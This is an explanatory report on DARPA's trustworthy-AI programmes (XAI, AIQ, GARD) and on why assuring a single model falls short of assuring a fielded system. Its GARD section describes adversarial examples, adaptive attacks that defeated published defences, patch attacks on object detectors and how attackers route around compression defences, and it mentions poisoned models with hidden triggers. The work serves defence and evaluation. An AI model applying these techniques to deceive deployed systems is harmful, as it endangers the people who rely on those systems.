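# DARPA's research on trustworthy AI, and the gap between assuring a model and assuring a system

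## DARPA, the service laboratories and two levels of assurance

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. It is part of the Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War. Since 2017, DARPA and the research laboratories of the Air Force, Army and Navy have funded work to make artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy enough for military use. Some of the researchers they fund try to make AI models explain their outputs. Others make models harder to deceive, or build safeguards that take over when a model steers an aircraft towards danger.

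The programmes test different things, but much of the work examines one trained model at a time. The military deploys larger systems that combine models, ordinary software, sensors, a vehicle and the people who use it. A good result for the model is some evidence about the whole system, but how much depends on how the parts affect one another, which is harder to measure than the accuracy of any single part.

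### How DARPA works

The Pentagon set up DARPA in 1958, partly in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. The agency runs no laboratories of its own. It has a staff of just over 200, including about 100 programme managers, and spends its budget mainly through contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). In fiscal year 2020 companies did 62 percent of the research by value, universities 18 percent, and the government's own laboratories and other in-house researchers 11 percent. The budget has grown since then. DARPA puts it at $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027.

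Programme managers come from universities, companies and other parts of government. According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, the agency appoints them for two years and may extend this to four. In 2021 the usual stay was three to five years. Applicants submit a résumé and a proposal for a new programme. The proposal must answer a set of questions that DARPA calls the Heilmeier Catechism, including what exactly the applicant wants to do, how people do it today and which measurements would show success or failure.

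A DARPA programme manager has unusual freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service, the manager defines the technical problem, sets the milestones, selects the research teams and can end a project that misses its milestones. Outside peer review is optional, but the head of the manager's office and the director of DARPA must both agree before a programme starts or stops. At the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university science, review panels rank proposals and managers largely follow the ranking.

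A DARPA programme lasts three to five years on average, and the agency runs roughly 250 at a time, according to DARPA's *Our Research*. When one ends, the money goes elsewhere and the manager usually leaves. DARPA warns readers of its archive that the people who ran a finished programme may no longer be available to answer questions. For work on a result to continue after that, someone outside the agency has to take it up.

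Research teams apply to DARPA through a broad agency announcement, an open call in which the government describes a problem and bidders propose solutions. Each technical office keeps a general call open, and individual programmes issue more specific ones. Two of the six offices matter most for trustworthy AI. The Information Innovation Office covers AI, cyber security and manipulated media, and the Defense Sciences Office covers mathematics, modelling, the physical sciences and how people and machines work together. In May 2026 DARPA renamed the Information Innovation Office the Information Processing Techniques Office, reviving a name from the 1960s (DARPA, 2026). The agency paused that office's general call during the change and promised revised requirements within weeks, according to DefenseScoop's *Why DARPA just renamed and reshaped 2 key technology offices* (2026).

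DARPA's place in the Pentagon's budget also limits what its programmes can settle. The Pentagon sorts research money into numbered categories that run from basic research (6.1) to upgrades of systems already in service (6.7). Nearly all of DARPA's money falls into the first three. In fiscal year 2021, 15 percent went to basic research, 39 percent to applied research and 44 percent to advanced technology development. Component prototypes for a planned system belong to category 6.4, and development of the system itself to 6.5. DARPA builds demonstrators, some of them complete aircraft, but its involvement has usually ended before anyone assembles the version that troops will use.

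At an event on 27 March 2024 hosted by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, estimated that "probably something like 70 percent" of DARPA's programmes had some AI, machine learning or autonomy in them (transcript in CSIS, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). His spoken estimate was broad enough to include a biology programme that uses machine learning to sort its data, so it cannot be used to work out how many programmes study whether AI deserves trust.

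Turek said his office wants AI "that we can bet our lives on" without being foolish to do so. He saw little commercial pressure to develop it, because companies can start with uses where mistakes do little harm, such as summarising documents. The military, however, may be forced by an adversary to use AI where a wrong recommendation kills someone. He said that finding better ways to evaluate AI for critical decisions was one of the most important open problems.

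*Is Your Tech Vision Crazy Enough?* (Zoldi, 2026) reports a May 2026 speech in which DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said the agency had made a $2 billion bet on AI in 2018 and launched 130 programmes with it. Zoldi does not update Turek's percentage, which is now two and a half years old and probably low.

### The service laboratories and the testers

The Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army Research Laboratory and the Naval Research Laboratory employ their own scientists, and each answers to its service. DARPA's founders kept the agency separate from the services' research so that it could pursue ideas for which no service had written a formal requirement. The service laboratories work much closer to such requirements. Blank (2025), in *The Department of War Just Shot the Accountants and Opted for Speed*, described the usual process: a service forecasts its needs, its laboratories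 develop the technology and test prototypes for three to six years, and the service then chooses a company, which takes another three or four years to refine the product.

In practice, the two kinds of organisation overlap. DARPA funds work in government laboratories and borrows the services' aircraft and test ranges, while the laboratories also run their own AI projects. For example, in August 2023 the Air Force flew an uncrewed XQ-58A jet with neural networks that its laboratory had developed and trained, according to a caption in the Department of Defense's *DARPA Aims to Develop AI, Autonomy Applications Warfighters Can Trust* (2024). The flight used simulated opponents and mock weapons.

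Neither DARPA nor a service laboratory decides whether a finished system is fit for use. For a major purchase, the office that manages the programme writes a master test plan and names a chief developmental tester, according to *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff. Developmental testers check whether the system meets its written requirements. Operational testers later check whether troops can carry out the mission with it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational testing and judges what the Pentagon calls effectiveness and suitability.

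A strict sequence of this kind suits AI badly because developers keep retraining models after the early tests, and the Pentagon has begun to merge the stages. It has also struggled to settle who is responsible for what. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) urged the Air Force to appoint a senior champion for AI testing and define the reporting lines between the units involved. A January 2026 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, reported by MeriTalk, grouped the Pentagon's main innovation bodies under the under secretary for research and engineering. DARPA is now in the same group as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which writes guidance on testing AI.

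### What assurance means

A small drone might be ordered to follow one truck in a convoy and stay out of a no-fly zone. A detector, a neural network, draws a box around each vehicle in every frame of video. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame so that the drone keeps to the same truck. A planner computes where the drone should fly next. An operator on the ground watches the video and can take over.

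The detector is a learning-enabled component, which means it is part of a larger system and its behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules that programmers wrote. The drone's tracker is also one, but the planner follows written rules.

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that something will behave as required in stated conditions. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, considers a system assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to permit its use in specified contexts (*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, 2021). A drone can behave perfectly and still lack assurance if nobody has the evidence to show it. Tate compares this to early civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it would hold.

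Model-level assurance is evidence about one trained model by itself, such as its accuracy, its robustness or a proof about its outputs. An example is a test in which the detector finds the trucks in 95 percent of 10,000 labelled photographs. System-level assurance is evidence about the whole fielded system, including how models, software, hardware and people affect one another. For the drone, it would have to show that the aircraft follows the right truck, keeps out of the forbidden zone and gives the operator enough warning to correct a mistake. The Pentagon divides testing similarly. CDAO (2024) published four frameworks for testing AI, one for the model and the others for its integration with people, its integration with other equipment, and its performance in operations.

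Tate also counts the operator as part of the system. He says a trustworthy system must do its job, avoid doing harm, and be one that its intended users will dependably use correctly. His evidence for the last condition is software that interprets medical images. It helped doctors find more cancers in controlled experiments, but in ordinary clinical practice it raised costs without raising detection rates, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that doctors behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Whatever the cause, testing the software alone could not have uncovered the problem.

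Engineers collect the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety or security claim to its supporting evidence. For the drone, the top claim might be that in daylight, over open ground, it follows the chosen truck and never enters the no-fly zone. This claim rests on narrower claims about the detector, the tracker, the planner and the operator, each supported by test results or proofs. The argument also needs a claim about every connection between parts, for example that the tracker can handle the kind of boxes the detector produces. Without these claims, even excellent evidence for each part does not establish the top claim. The required case also depends on the decision, so permission to fly over a town requires a stronger case than permission to fly over an empty test range.

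The 95 percent figure depends heavily on the conditions "in daylight, over open ground". Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained on pictures of trucks in the desert may miss the same trucks under snow, even though its 95 percent figure is still correct for desert pictures.

### Why the parts do not add up

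Suppose that the detector, the tracker and the planner each make an error in 50 of 1,000 missions, and that the drone succeeds only when all three are right. It succeeds in 950 missions if the three stages always err on the same 50, and in 850 if no two stages ever err on the same mission. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one stage doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the success rate is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7 percent.

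If the three stages err with probabilities e₁, e₂ and e₃, the chance that all are correct lies between 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + e₃) and 1 minus the largest of the three. The lower limit falls quickly as stages are added. If ten stages are each correct 95 percent of the time, all ten are correct in about 60 percent of cases when their errors are independent, and possibly in only 50 percent when they are not. For all three of the drone's stages to be correct 95 percent of the time, each would have to be correct about 98.3 percent of the time.

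With redundant parts, by contrast, correlated failures make the system less reliable. Suppose the drone has two cameras, either of which is enough, and each fails on 5 percent of flights. If the failures are independent, both cameras fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of flights. If they always coincide, both fail on 5 percent of flights, twenty times as many, and the second camera does not improve reliability.

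| How the errors fall | All three stages right | Both cameras fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same occasion | 85% | 0% |
| Independently | 85.7% | 0.25% |
| Always on the same occasion | 95% | 5% |

Assuming independence is nearly the most cautious choice for the chain but close to the most optimistic for the pair of cameras, where the assumption is easy to get wrong. Suppose fog covers one flight in ten, each camera fails on 41 percent of foggy flights and 1 percent of clear ones, and the failures are independent within each kind of weather. Each camera still fails on 5 percent of flights overall, but both fail together on about 1.7 percent, almost seven times the rate if their failures were fully independent, because fog affects both cameras at once. Two detectors trained on the same photographs share blind spots in much the same way.

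A real drone can also perform better than these numbers, because the limits for the chain apply only where no later stage corrects an earlier mistake. The tracker may keep following the truck through a few frames in which the detector missed it, or the operator may notice that the drone has switched to the wrong vehicle.

They also apply only if each stage errs 5 percent of the time inside the drone, which is the weaker assumption. The chance that all three stages are right is the chance that the detector is right, times the chance that the tracker is right given the detector's output, times the chance that the planner is right given the tracker's output. Testers who examine the parts separately instead measure, for example, how the tracker performs on its own test data.

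Suppose those data were hand-drawn boxes, each fitted closely around a truck, while the detector's testers counted a box as correct if it covered at least half of the vehicle. In flight, the detector's boxes wobble from frame to frame. Nearly all of them still count as correct, but the wobble shows up as motion in the tracker's calculations, and the tracker loses the truck. If the tracker now succeeds in only 70 percent of the cases in which the detector was right, and the planner still succeeds in 95 percent, the drone succeeds in 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.95, or 63 percent, of missions. The figure of 70 percent is invented, but no arithmetic on the separate test scores could have ruled it out, because the apparent worst case of 85 percent applied to a different set of inputs.

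This is distribution shift again, but it arises inside the machine, so it can happen even when the weather and the trucks are exactly as the testers expected. It can also create a feedback loop. To stay clear of the no-fly zone, the planner may send the drone low and to one side, which gives the camera a slanting view of the convoy that the detector's training pictures never included. The detector's boxes get worse, which makes the tracker's estimates worse, and the planner uses those estimates to compute its next move.

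Conventional software has integration failures too, but its engineers can usually specify which inputs a component accepts and what it will do with them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats rule-based AI as ordinary software, with no special difficulty in inferring the system's behaviour from a component's. It treats machine learning differently, because a small change in the input can change a learned model's output sharply, and the model's millions of parameters have no plain meaning that an engineer could inspect. The guidebook concludes that exhaustive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that testers cannot safely generalise from particular results.

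Flying the assembled drone avoids the problem of mismatched test data, but it takes many flights. To be 95 percent confident that the drone fails on fewer than one mission in a hundred, testers need about 300 flights without a failure, all in conditions representative of its intended use. If the developers then retrain the detector, the tracker receives a new kind of box, and the results of the 300 flights no longer apply to the updated drone.

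## Explaining and predicting a single model: the XAI and AIQ programmes

An operator who could see why the convoy drone's detector had picked out a vehicle might notice a mistake before the drone followed the wrong truck. DARPA launched its Explainable AI programme (XAI) in May 2017 to give users that kind of insight. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the agency's goal as AI that could explain its reasons, make its strengths and weaknesses clear and let people foresee how it would behave in new situations. David Gunning managed the four-year programme, and David Aha led its evaluation at the Naval Research Laboratory.

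At the time, the most accurate models were often the hardest to understand. A decision tree sorts its input through a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow, whereas a deep neural network passes it through millions of multiplications. Gunning and Aha graphed this as a trade-off between performance and explainability, although the graph was illustrative and did not plot measurements.

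### What the XAI teams built

Eleven teams from universities and companies developed explanation methods, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams altered neural networks so that their internal features matched things people recognise. Others used models with a readable structure from the start, or fitted a simpler model to the behaviour of a finished network without examining its internals. DARPA set the teams two kinds of problem: helping an analyst sort through images, video and text, and helping an operator decide which tasks to hand to an autonomous machine.

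A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to mark the areas that most influenced a model's answer. Raytheon BBN Technologies used a version that measures how strongly the score for an answer depends on each feature the network has detected, then adds the features together, weighted by that dependence. If the drone's detector labels a vehicle a truck, a hot spot over the cargo bed is reassuring, but one over the road suggests that the network has only learned that trucks appear on roads. The team also matched individual units inside the network to concepts, so that the software could produce sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

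Software from SRI International, a research institute in California, used attention weights to find the evidence for an answer and displayed that evidence beside a written justification. Attention weights are numbers, computed by some networks, that set how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the calculation.

A team at Rutgers University explained models using Bayesian teaching, a method that searches for the few examples most likely to lead a person to infer what the model has inferred. Rutgers and GE Healthcare tried it on software that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in medical images. Radiologists saw each new image next to examples that the software had learned to class as collapsed or healthy. Turek's July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report that radiologists in a user study could predict the software's answer better than they could identify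 the condition. The explanation had taught them how the software behaved, which was XAI's goal, but this result does not show whether it made them better at finding collapsed lungs.

Charles River Analytics, a company in Massachusetts, developed software called CAMEL to identify what causes a network's output. CAMEL finds how the network represents a concept that people use, such as a pedestrian. It then adds or removes the concept, records how the output changes, and builds a causal model from the results. A saliency map shows which parts of the input a network used as evidence. CAMEL's experiments also indicate what the output would have been if the evidence had been different.

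### Testing explanations on people

An explanation can please people without helping them, so the programme measured several effects separately. The psychologists, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reasoned that a good explanation improves the user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the AI works and where it fails. A better mental model should improve the user's performance and help them trust the AI appropriately, relying on it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers asked participants to rate the explanations and predict what the AI would do next, and scored their performance on the task.

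The Naval Research Laboratory's framework called for four versions of each experiment. Participants used the explainable system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and a control group used a standard system that could not explain anything. Comparison with the control would show whether a team had sacrificed accuracy to make its model explainable. But in the first phase each team chose its own test problem and ran its own experiments, which made the results hard to compare and let a team pick a problem that suited its method.

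About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies, by Turek's count. Some 10,800, or 85 percent, did an experiment without supervision, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video. Online studies are a cheap way to test whether an explanation is clear, but their participants are a poor substitute for an analyst or a drone operator under pressure.

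Turek reported that users preferred AI that explained its decisions, but that the effect on their performance depended on the task. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases. But the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Results could also change over time, so a single session may not predict how someone will use the system after a month. In work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, letting users give the AI written advice raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone.

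*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports Charles River's main study, in which participants played a small custom game built in StarCraft II, a strategy game. They played alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after CAMEL had explained it. The explanations improved both their mental models and their joint performance with the AI. Practice could account for some of this. The team found no significant improvement without explanations, but that is weaker evidence than showing that there was none. The team had also designed the game so that the AI would be useful in some situations and weak in others, which gave players who understood the difference a clearer advantage than they would have in most real tasks.

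The research also helped developers. The Berkeley team's "guided zoom" technique compares the evidence behind a decision with the evidence the network relied on during training, and corrects some of the network's initial errors. It raised accuracy from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on a set of aircraft pictures and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds. At Carnegie Mellon University, a person using an XAI tool was better than the automated systems available in September 2020 at identifying poisoned models, in which an attacker has planted a hidden trigger.

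Later research has been less encouraging about how users respond to explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants. People and AI together did better than the AI alone, but people who saw an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. This seems to conflict with Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Both can be true, because users can spot an error when a heat map highlights an obviously wrong area but may miss one when the AI gives a fluent justification. Adding an explanation therefore can't be assumed to make a user more careful.

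A hypothetical example shows how explanations can improve average performance while increasing dangerous mistakes. An operator reviews 100 identifications by an AI, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without explanations, the operator accepts 80 of the right ones and rejects 7 of the wrong ones, making 87 good decisions. With explanations, the operator trusts the AI more, accepts 88 of the right ones and rejects only 3 of the wrong ones, making 91 good decisions. The team now does better than the AI alone, but the number of false identifications it accepts has risen from 3 to 7, so the explanations have done harm if accepting one means attacking the wrong vehicle.

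*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey by Rong and colleagues, gathered 97 papers with user studies from nine major conferences. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, the studies' results on trust, usability, understanding and joint performance were often inconsistent. Rong and colleagues attributed this mainly to differences in how researchers ran the evaluations. XAI's common framework was an attempt to address this problem, but the field did not settle on one method.

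XAI's experiments included a person, so they tested more than the model alone. But they covered only one model at a time, and a correct explanation of the detector does not help if the tracker then switches to another vehicle. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is also a priority of AI Forge, a 2026 research agenda shared with universities and AI companies.

### What AIQ would guarantee

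Users in XAI had to judge for themselves whether a model would get the next case right. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme is funding researchers to calculate this in advance. Patrick Shafto, who had led the Rutgers team in XAI, became AIQ's programme manager. The programme covers generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots.

Developers usually evaluate a language model with a set of questions. In DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024), Shafto objected that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question, so a good score is weak evidence about real use. The important property is generalisation, meaning how well the model performs on inputs the testers did not try. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), set out the hypothesis that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling,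 can guarantee what a model is able to do.

The call described three levels of capability. For a specific problem, researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its score on others. For a class of problems, such as logical reasoning, they try to predict performance across the whole class and on combinations of skills. For instance, a model that can read a table and add may not be able to add up the figures in a table. For what DARPA calls natural classes, researchers start with a class of problems and work out which model design suits it best. The call's example is whether Llama, a language model from Meta, or Phi-2, from Microsoft, would be better at logical reasoning. Some of the mathematics the call cites might answer such a question before anyone trains the model.

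DARPA uses "composition" to mean combining skills within one model. Predicting whether a language model can combine reading with arithmetic is a different problem from predicting whether a detector will work with a tracker. None of the three levels covers a machine built from several components.

For specific problems, the target is a prediction within 5 percent of the actual test result. That would be useful for a model that gets 80 percent of its answers right, but it is too coarse for one that must almost never fail, because a predicted score of 99 percent could mean a true error rate from zero to about 6 percent.

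DARPA divided AIQ's work between theorists, who derive the guarantees, and testers, who check them on real models, and it barred any organisation from doing both. In XAI's first phase, the teams had run experiments on their own explanations. AIQ's testers must evaluate Llama and at least one other model from a list that includes image classifiers and image generators. HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, a copy of an early notice, gives the aim as assessing capabilities "without access to internals". That would suit a military buyer whose supplier keeps the model secret, but some methods suggested in the full call, such as analysing a model's architecture, require knowledge of its design.

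The programme has two 18-month phases. DARPA awarded SRI International a contract of about $1.8 million on 15 May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025), a copy of the official notice. That month it also awarded Kitware, a software company in New York State, a three-year contract worth up to $3.7 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001125CE017*.

### MAGNET and the first year of results

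Kitware is building the Mathematical Assurance of Generative AI Network Evaluation Toolkit, or MAGNET. According to *MAGNET* (2025), a workshop paper, a researcher will write a theoretical claim on a structured "evaluation card", and the software will run repeatable experiments to check it. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) compares the card to a contract between developers and evaluators, since it also records the conditions under which the claim should hold. A card might state that if a model's answers vary by less than some amount when testers reword ten questions, its score on a thousand reworded questions will stay within 5 percent of its original score. MAGNET would then test this claim on many models and question sets, including difficult ones from outside the material the theory was meant for.

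Experiments of this kind can show that a theorem's assumptions do not hold for a real model, in which case the theorem gives no assurance about that model. A military user would need this check more than any other check, because mathematicians often prove results for simplified networks. The experiments can't prove a guarantee, because they cover only the cases that someone runs, and they can't refute a valid theorem.

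In July 2026, Shafto gave a keynote at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul. In the abstract, published in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, Shafto promised an account of progress after one year and wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that the keynote covered work using AI to translate theories into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. These checks catch faulty proofs, but a correct proof may still rest on assumptions that no real model meets.

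Neither Shafto's abstract nor Kitware's account gives a figure for how close any prediction has come to the 5 percent target. The *MAGNET* paper, written while the toolkit was still a prototype, contains no test results either. The workshop was open to the whole field, so its more than 100 accepted papers do not measure what DARPA's funding has produced. The lack of results may only reflect the schedule, since each phase ends with a formal evaluation. If the first phase began with the contracts of May 2025, its evaluation is due around November 2026.

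*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supports work on numerical safety guarantees like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. But it concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems, though further work may change this.

### One guarantee, worked through

A simple guarantee about a model's error rate has existed for decades. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average measured on a sample is likely to be from the true average. If a model has a true error rate p, and testers measure an error rate p̂ on n independent items, then for any margin ε:

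P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

To get 95 percent confidence, testers set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin, which gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 items, this is √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The drone's detector missed the truck in 5 percent of 10,000 photographs, so the 95 percent confidence range for its true miss rate is 3.6 to 6.4 percent. If testers repeated the test many times with fresh photographs, at least 95 percent of the ranges they calculated would contain the true rate.

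The result holds for models of any size and doesn't require examining their internals. It is also conservative, and a method that accounts for how rare the errors are would narrow the margin here to about 0.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

| Independent test items | Margin at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points |
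| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points |

The items must be independent. If the 10,000 photographs are video frames from 100 flights, and the frames within each flight are nearly identical, the effective sample size is closer to 100, with a margin of 13.6 points. The margin for a subgroup also depends on how many items it contains. If only 100 of the photographs show trucks at dusk, the miss rate for those trucks is uncertain by 13.6 points, even though the overall rate is known to within 1.4 points.

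The formula also fails on the training photographs, because the developers chose the model to fit them. Requiring the limit to hold for every model that training could have produced solves this problem. With N possible models, the true error exceeds the training error by no more than √(ln(N / 0.05) / 2n), again with 95 percent confidence. A small detector might have 10 million parameters, each stored in 32 bits, which allows 2^320,000,000 possible models. With one million training photographs, the margin is about 1,050 percentage points. An error rate cannot exceed 100 percent, so this guarantee is correct but useless. Reducing the margin to 5 points with this method would take about 44 billion photographs.

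AIQ's theorists need a way to rule out most of those possible models. One tool DARPA suggests in its call is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a model's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. A model with a strict limit cannot fit arbitrary patterns in its training data, so good results in training are better evidence of how it will perform on new inputs.

The guarantee from the 10,000 test photographs is most useful to the drone's designer for rejecting a detector. If the design allows the detector to miss at most 3 percent of trucks in pictures like these, a range of 3.6 to 6.4 percent rules it out without a test flight. Approving a detector is harder, because the miss rate is an average that does not show when the misses occur. A camera that takes 10 frames a second produces 6,000 frames in a ten-minute mission, and the detector will miss the truck in about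 300 of them. The tracker can fill the gaps if those frames are scattered through the flight, but if they are consecutive, the drone loses sight of the truck for 30 seconds.

Distribution shift invalidates the guarantee even when the test items are independent. If a share d of the frames in flight shows the convoy from unfamiliar angles, the detector could miss the truck in all of those frames. Its miss rate over the mission could be as high as 0.064 × (1 − d) + d. When d is 10 percent, this upper limit rises from 6.4 to almost 16 percent. No test of the detector alone can measure d, because d depends on the planner's route. An enemy who can alter what the camera sees can also increase d.

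## Defending a model against deliberate deception: the GARD programme

An enemy might be able to make the convoy drone lose its truck, even from a familiar camera angle, by putting a printed pattern on the truck's roof. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. DARPA (2019) announced a programme on this problem, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), and gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, though a person would have read it easily.

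### Small changes that add up

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. If f is the model, x is an image and y is its correct label, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that produces a wrong answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on a fixed set of images. The attacker instead holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to increase the error, while keeping ‖δ‖ small.

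A simplified example shows why changes too faint to see can matter. Suppose the detector's score for "truck" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a colour image 224 pixels square. Every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, and the pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker who changes each number by 0.01, always in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.004. The same thing happens in real networks, though they are more complicated, so a model can pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise.

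A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and all its parameters. In a black-box attack, they can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. In a transfer attack, they can't query the target at all, so they typically build the input against another model and hope it also works on the target. The threat model also limits how the attacker can change the input. Someone who tampers with a digital image might alter every pixel slightly, whereas someone with a sticker can alter a small area as much as they like.

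An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and got past all of them. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive attacks, but researchers commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Most of the thirteen defences added no robustness. No single attack worked against every defence, so the researchers concluded that adaptive testing always takes skilled work on the specific defence.

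### What GARD asked for

GARD's teams were starting work at about the time these results appeared. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described a 48-month programme in three phases, with an assumed start in December 2019. The first strand, on theory, would look for the causes of models' vulnerability, the second would develop defences against broad classes of attack, and the third would build a platform for testing those defences. DARPA barred any organisation from both developing defences and running the evaluation, as it later did in AIQ.

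Bruce Draper, who succeeded Hava Siegelmann as GARD's programme manager, said in the Open Source Initiative's podcast interview *Episode 6* that the programme had about 15 partners. Universities wrote most of the defences, while the nonprofit MITRE and companies such as IBM and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. Intel led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

DARPA scored a defence by the share of lost accuracy it recovered. If N is the model's accuracy without an attack, P its accuracy under attack and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence, the score is (M − P)/(N − P). For example, if an attack cuts a detector's accuracy from 90 to 10 percent and a defence raises it to 70 percent, the score is 60/80, or 0.75. The target was 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, which for this detector would mean 86 percent accuracy under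 attack.

A second score divided the new defence's gain by the gain from an established one. By the third phase, DARPA wanted a ratio of 3 for images and 100 for sound and video. A defence is unlikely to recover more accuracy than the attack removed, so a ratio of 100 was realistic only where the established defence recovered less than 1 percent of the loss.

Both scores depend on the attack, and a weak attack makes a defence look good. GARD was to use only published attacks, and DARPA placed developing new ones outside the teams' scope. The evaluators could add attacks newly published by other researchers and adapt them to GARD's scenarios. But Tramèr and colleagues had shown that even a strong published attack can miss a new defence's weakness. The rule may have loosened later, since *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) acknowledges funding under GARD's number.

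DARPA also excluded ordinary cyber security, military datasets and attacks on military systems. GARD was basic research, and its scenarios were not to imitate any particular military system. The agency's later SABER programme attacks fielded equipment. GARD was still broader than a test of one image classifier. Its second phase was to add several cameras or microphones, and its third was to combine different kinds of sensor and let a defence collect more data when needed. DARPA required at least one test with physical objects in each phase.

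### What the tools measured

The test platform, Armory, runs attacks against a model with and without a defence, so that different laboratories can repeat the same experiment. It draws many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that predates GARD and was expanded by the programme. Draper described ART as a tool for developers and Armory as one for the people who test their products. DARPA (2021) released both to the public, along with APRICOT, a set of images for studying physical patches. It also released a collection of "test dummies" from Google Research, which are defences with known faults that researchers can practise finding.

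Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for object detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. In 20 overhead scenes, which resemble the drone's view, an adversarial patch cut an undefended detector's score from 0.65 to 0.05. The detector missed 80 percent of the objects, up from 29 percent, and its false detections rose from about 3 per image to 56. An operator would probably notice that many false detections, but would still not know where the truck was.

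Armory's reference defence recompresses each image as a JPEG, which removes some fine detail. Against a weaker patch in the overhead scenes, the detector scored 0.43 without the defence and 0.40 with it. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, a test of physical patches, the strongest attack succeeded 99 percent of the time with or without the defence. Compression helped a little on satellite images. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)*, a medium-sized patch reduced the score to 0.071 without the defence and 0.094 with it. However, the defence also lowered the score on untouched images from 0.284 to 0.232.

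Armory has no result for the strongest patch in the camera-only overhead scenes with the defence on, because the attack needs to calculate how each pixel affects the error, and Armory's version of JPEG compression does not allow that calculation. Compression might not stop the attack, however, because attackers have a standard way to approximate such a step, as Tramèr and colleagues explain.

These reference results on small samples give other researchers a baseline for their defences, but they do not measure the best work of GARD's teams. Neither DARPA's web page for the programme (*GARD*) nor the 2021 release gives scores against the targets of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.95.

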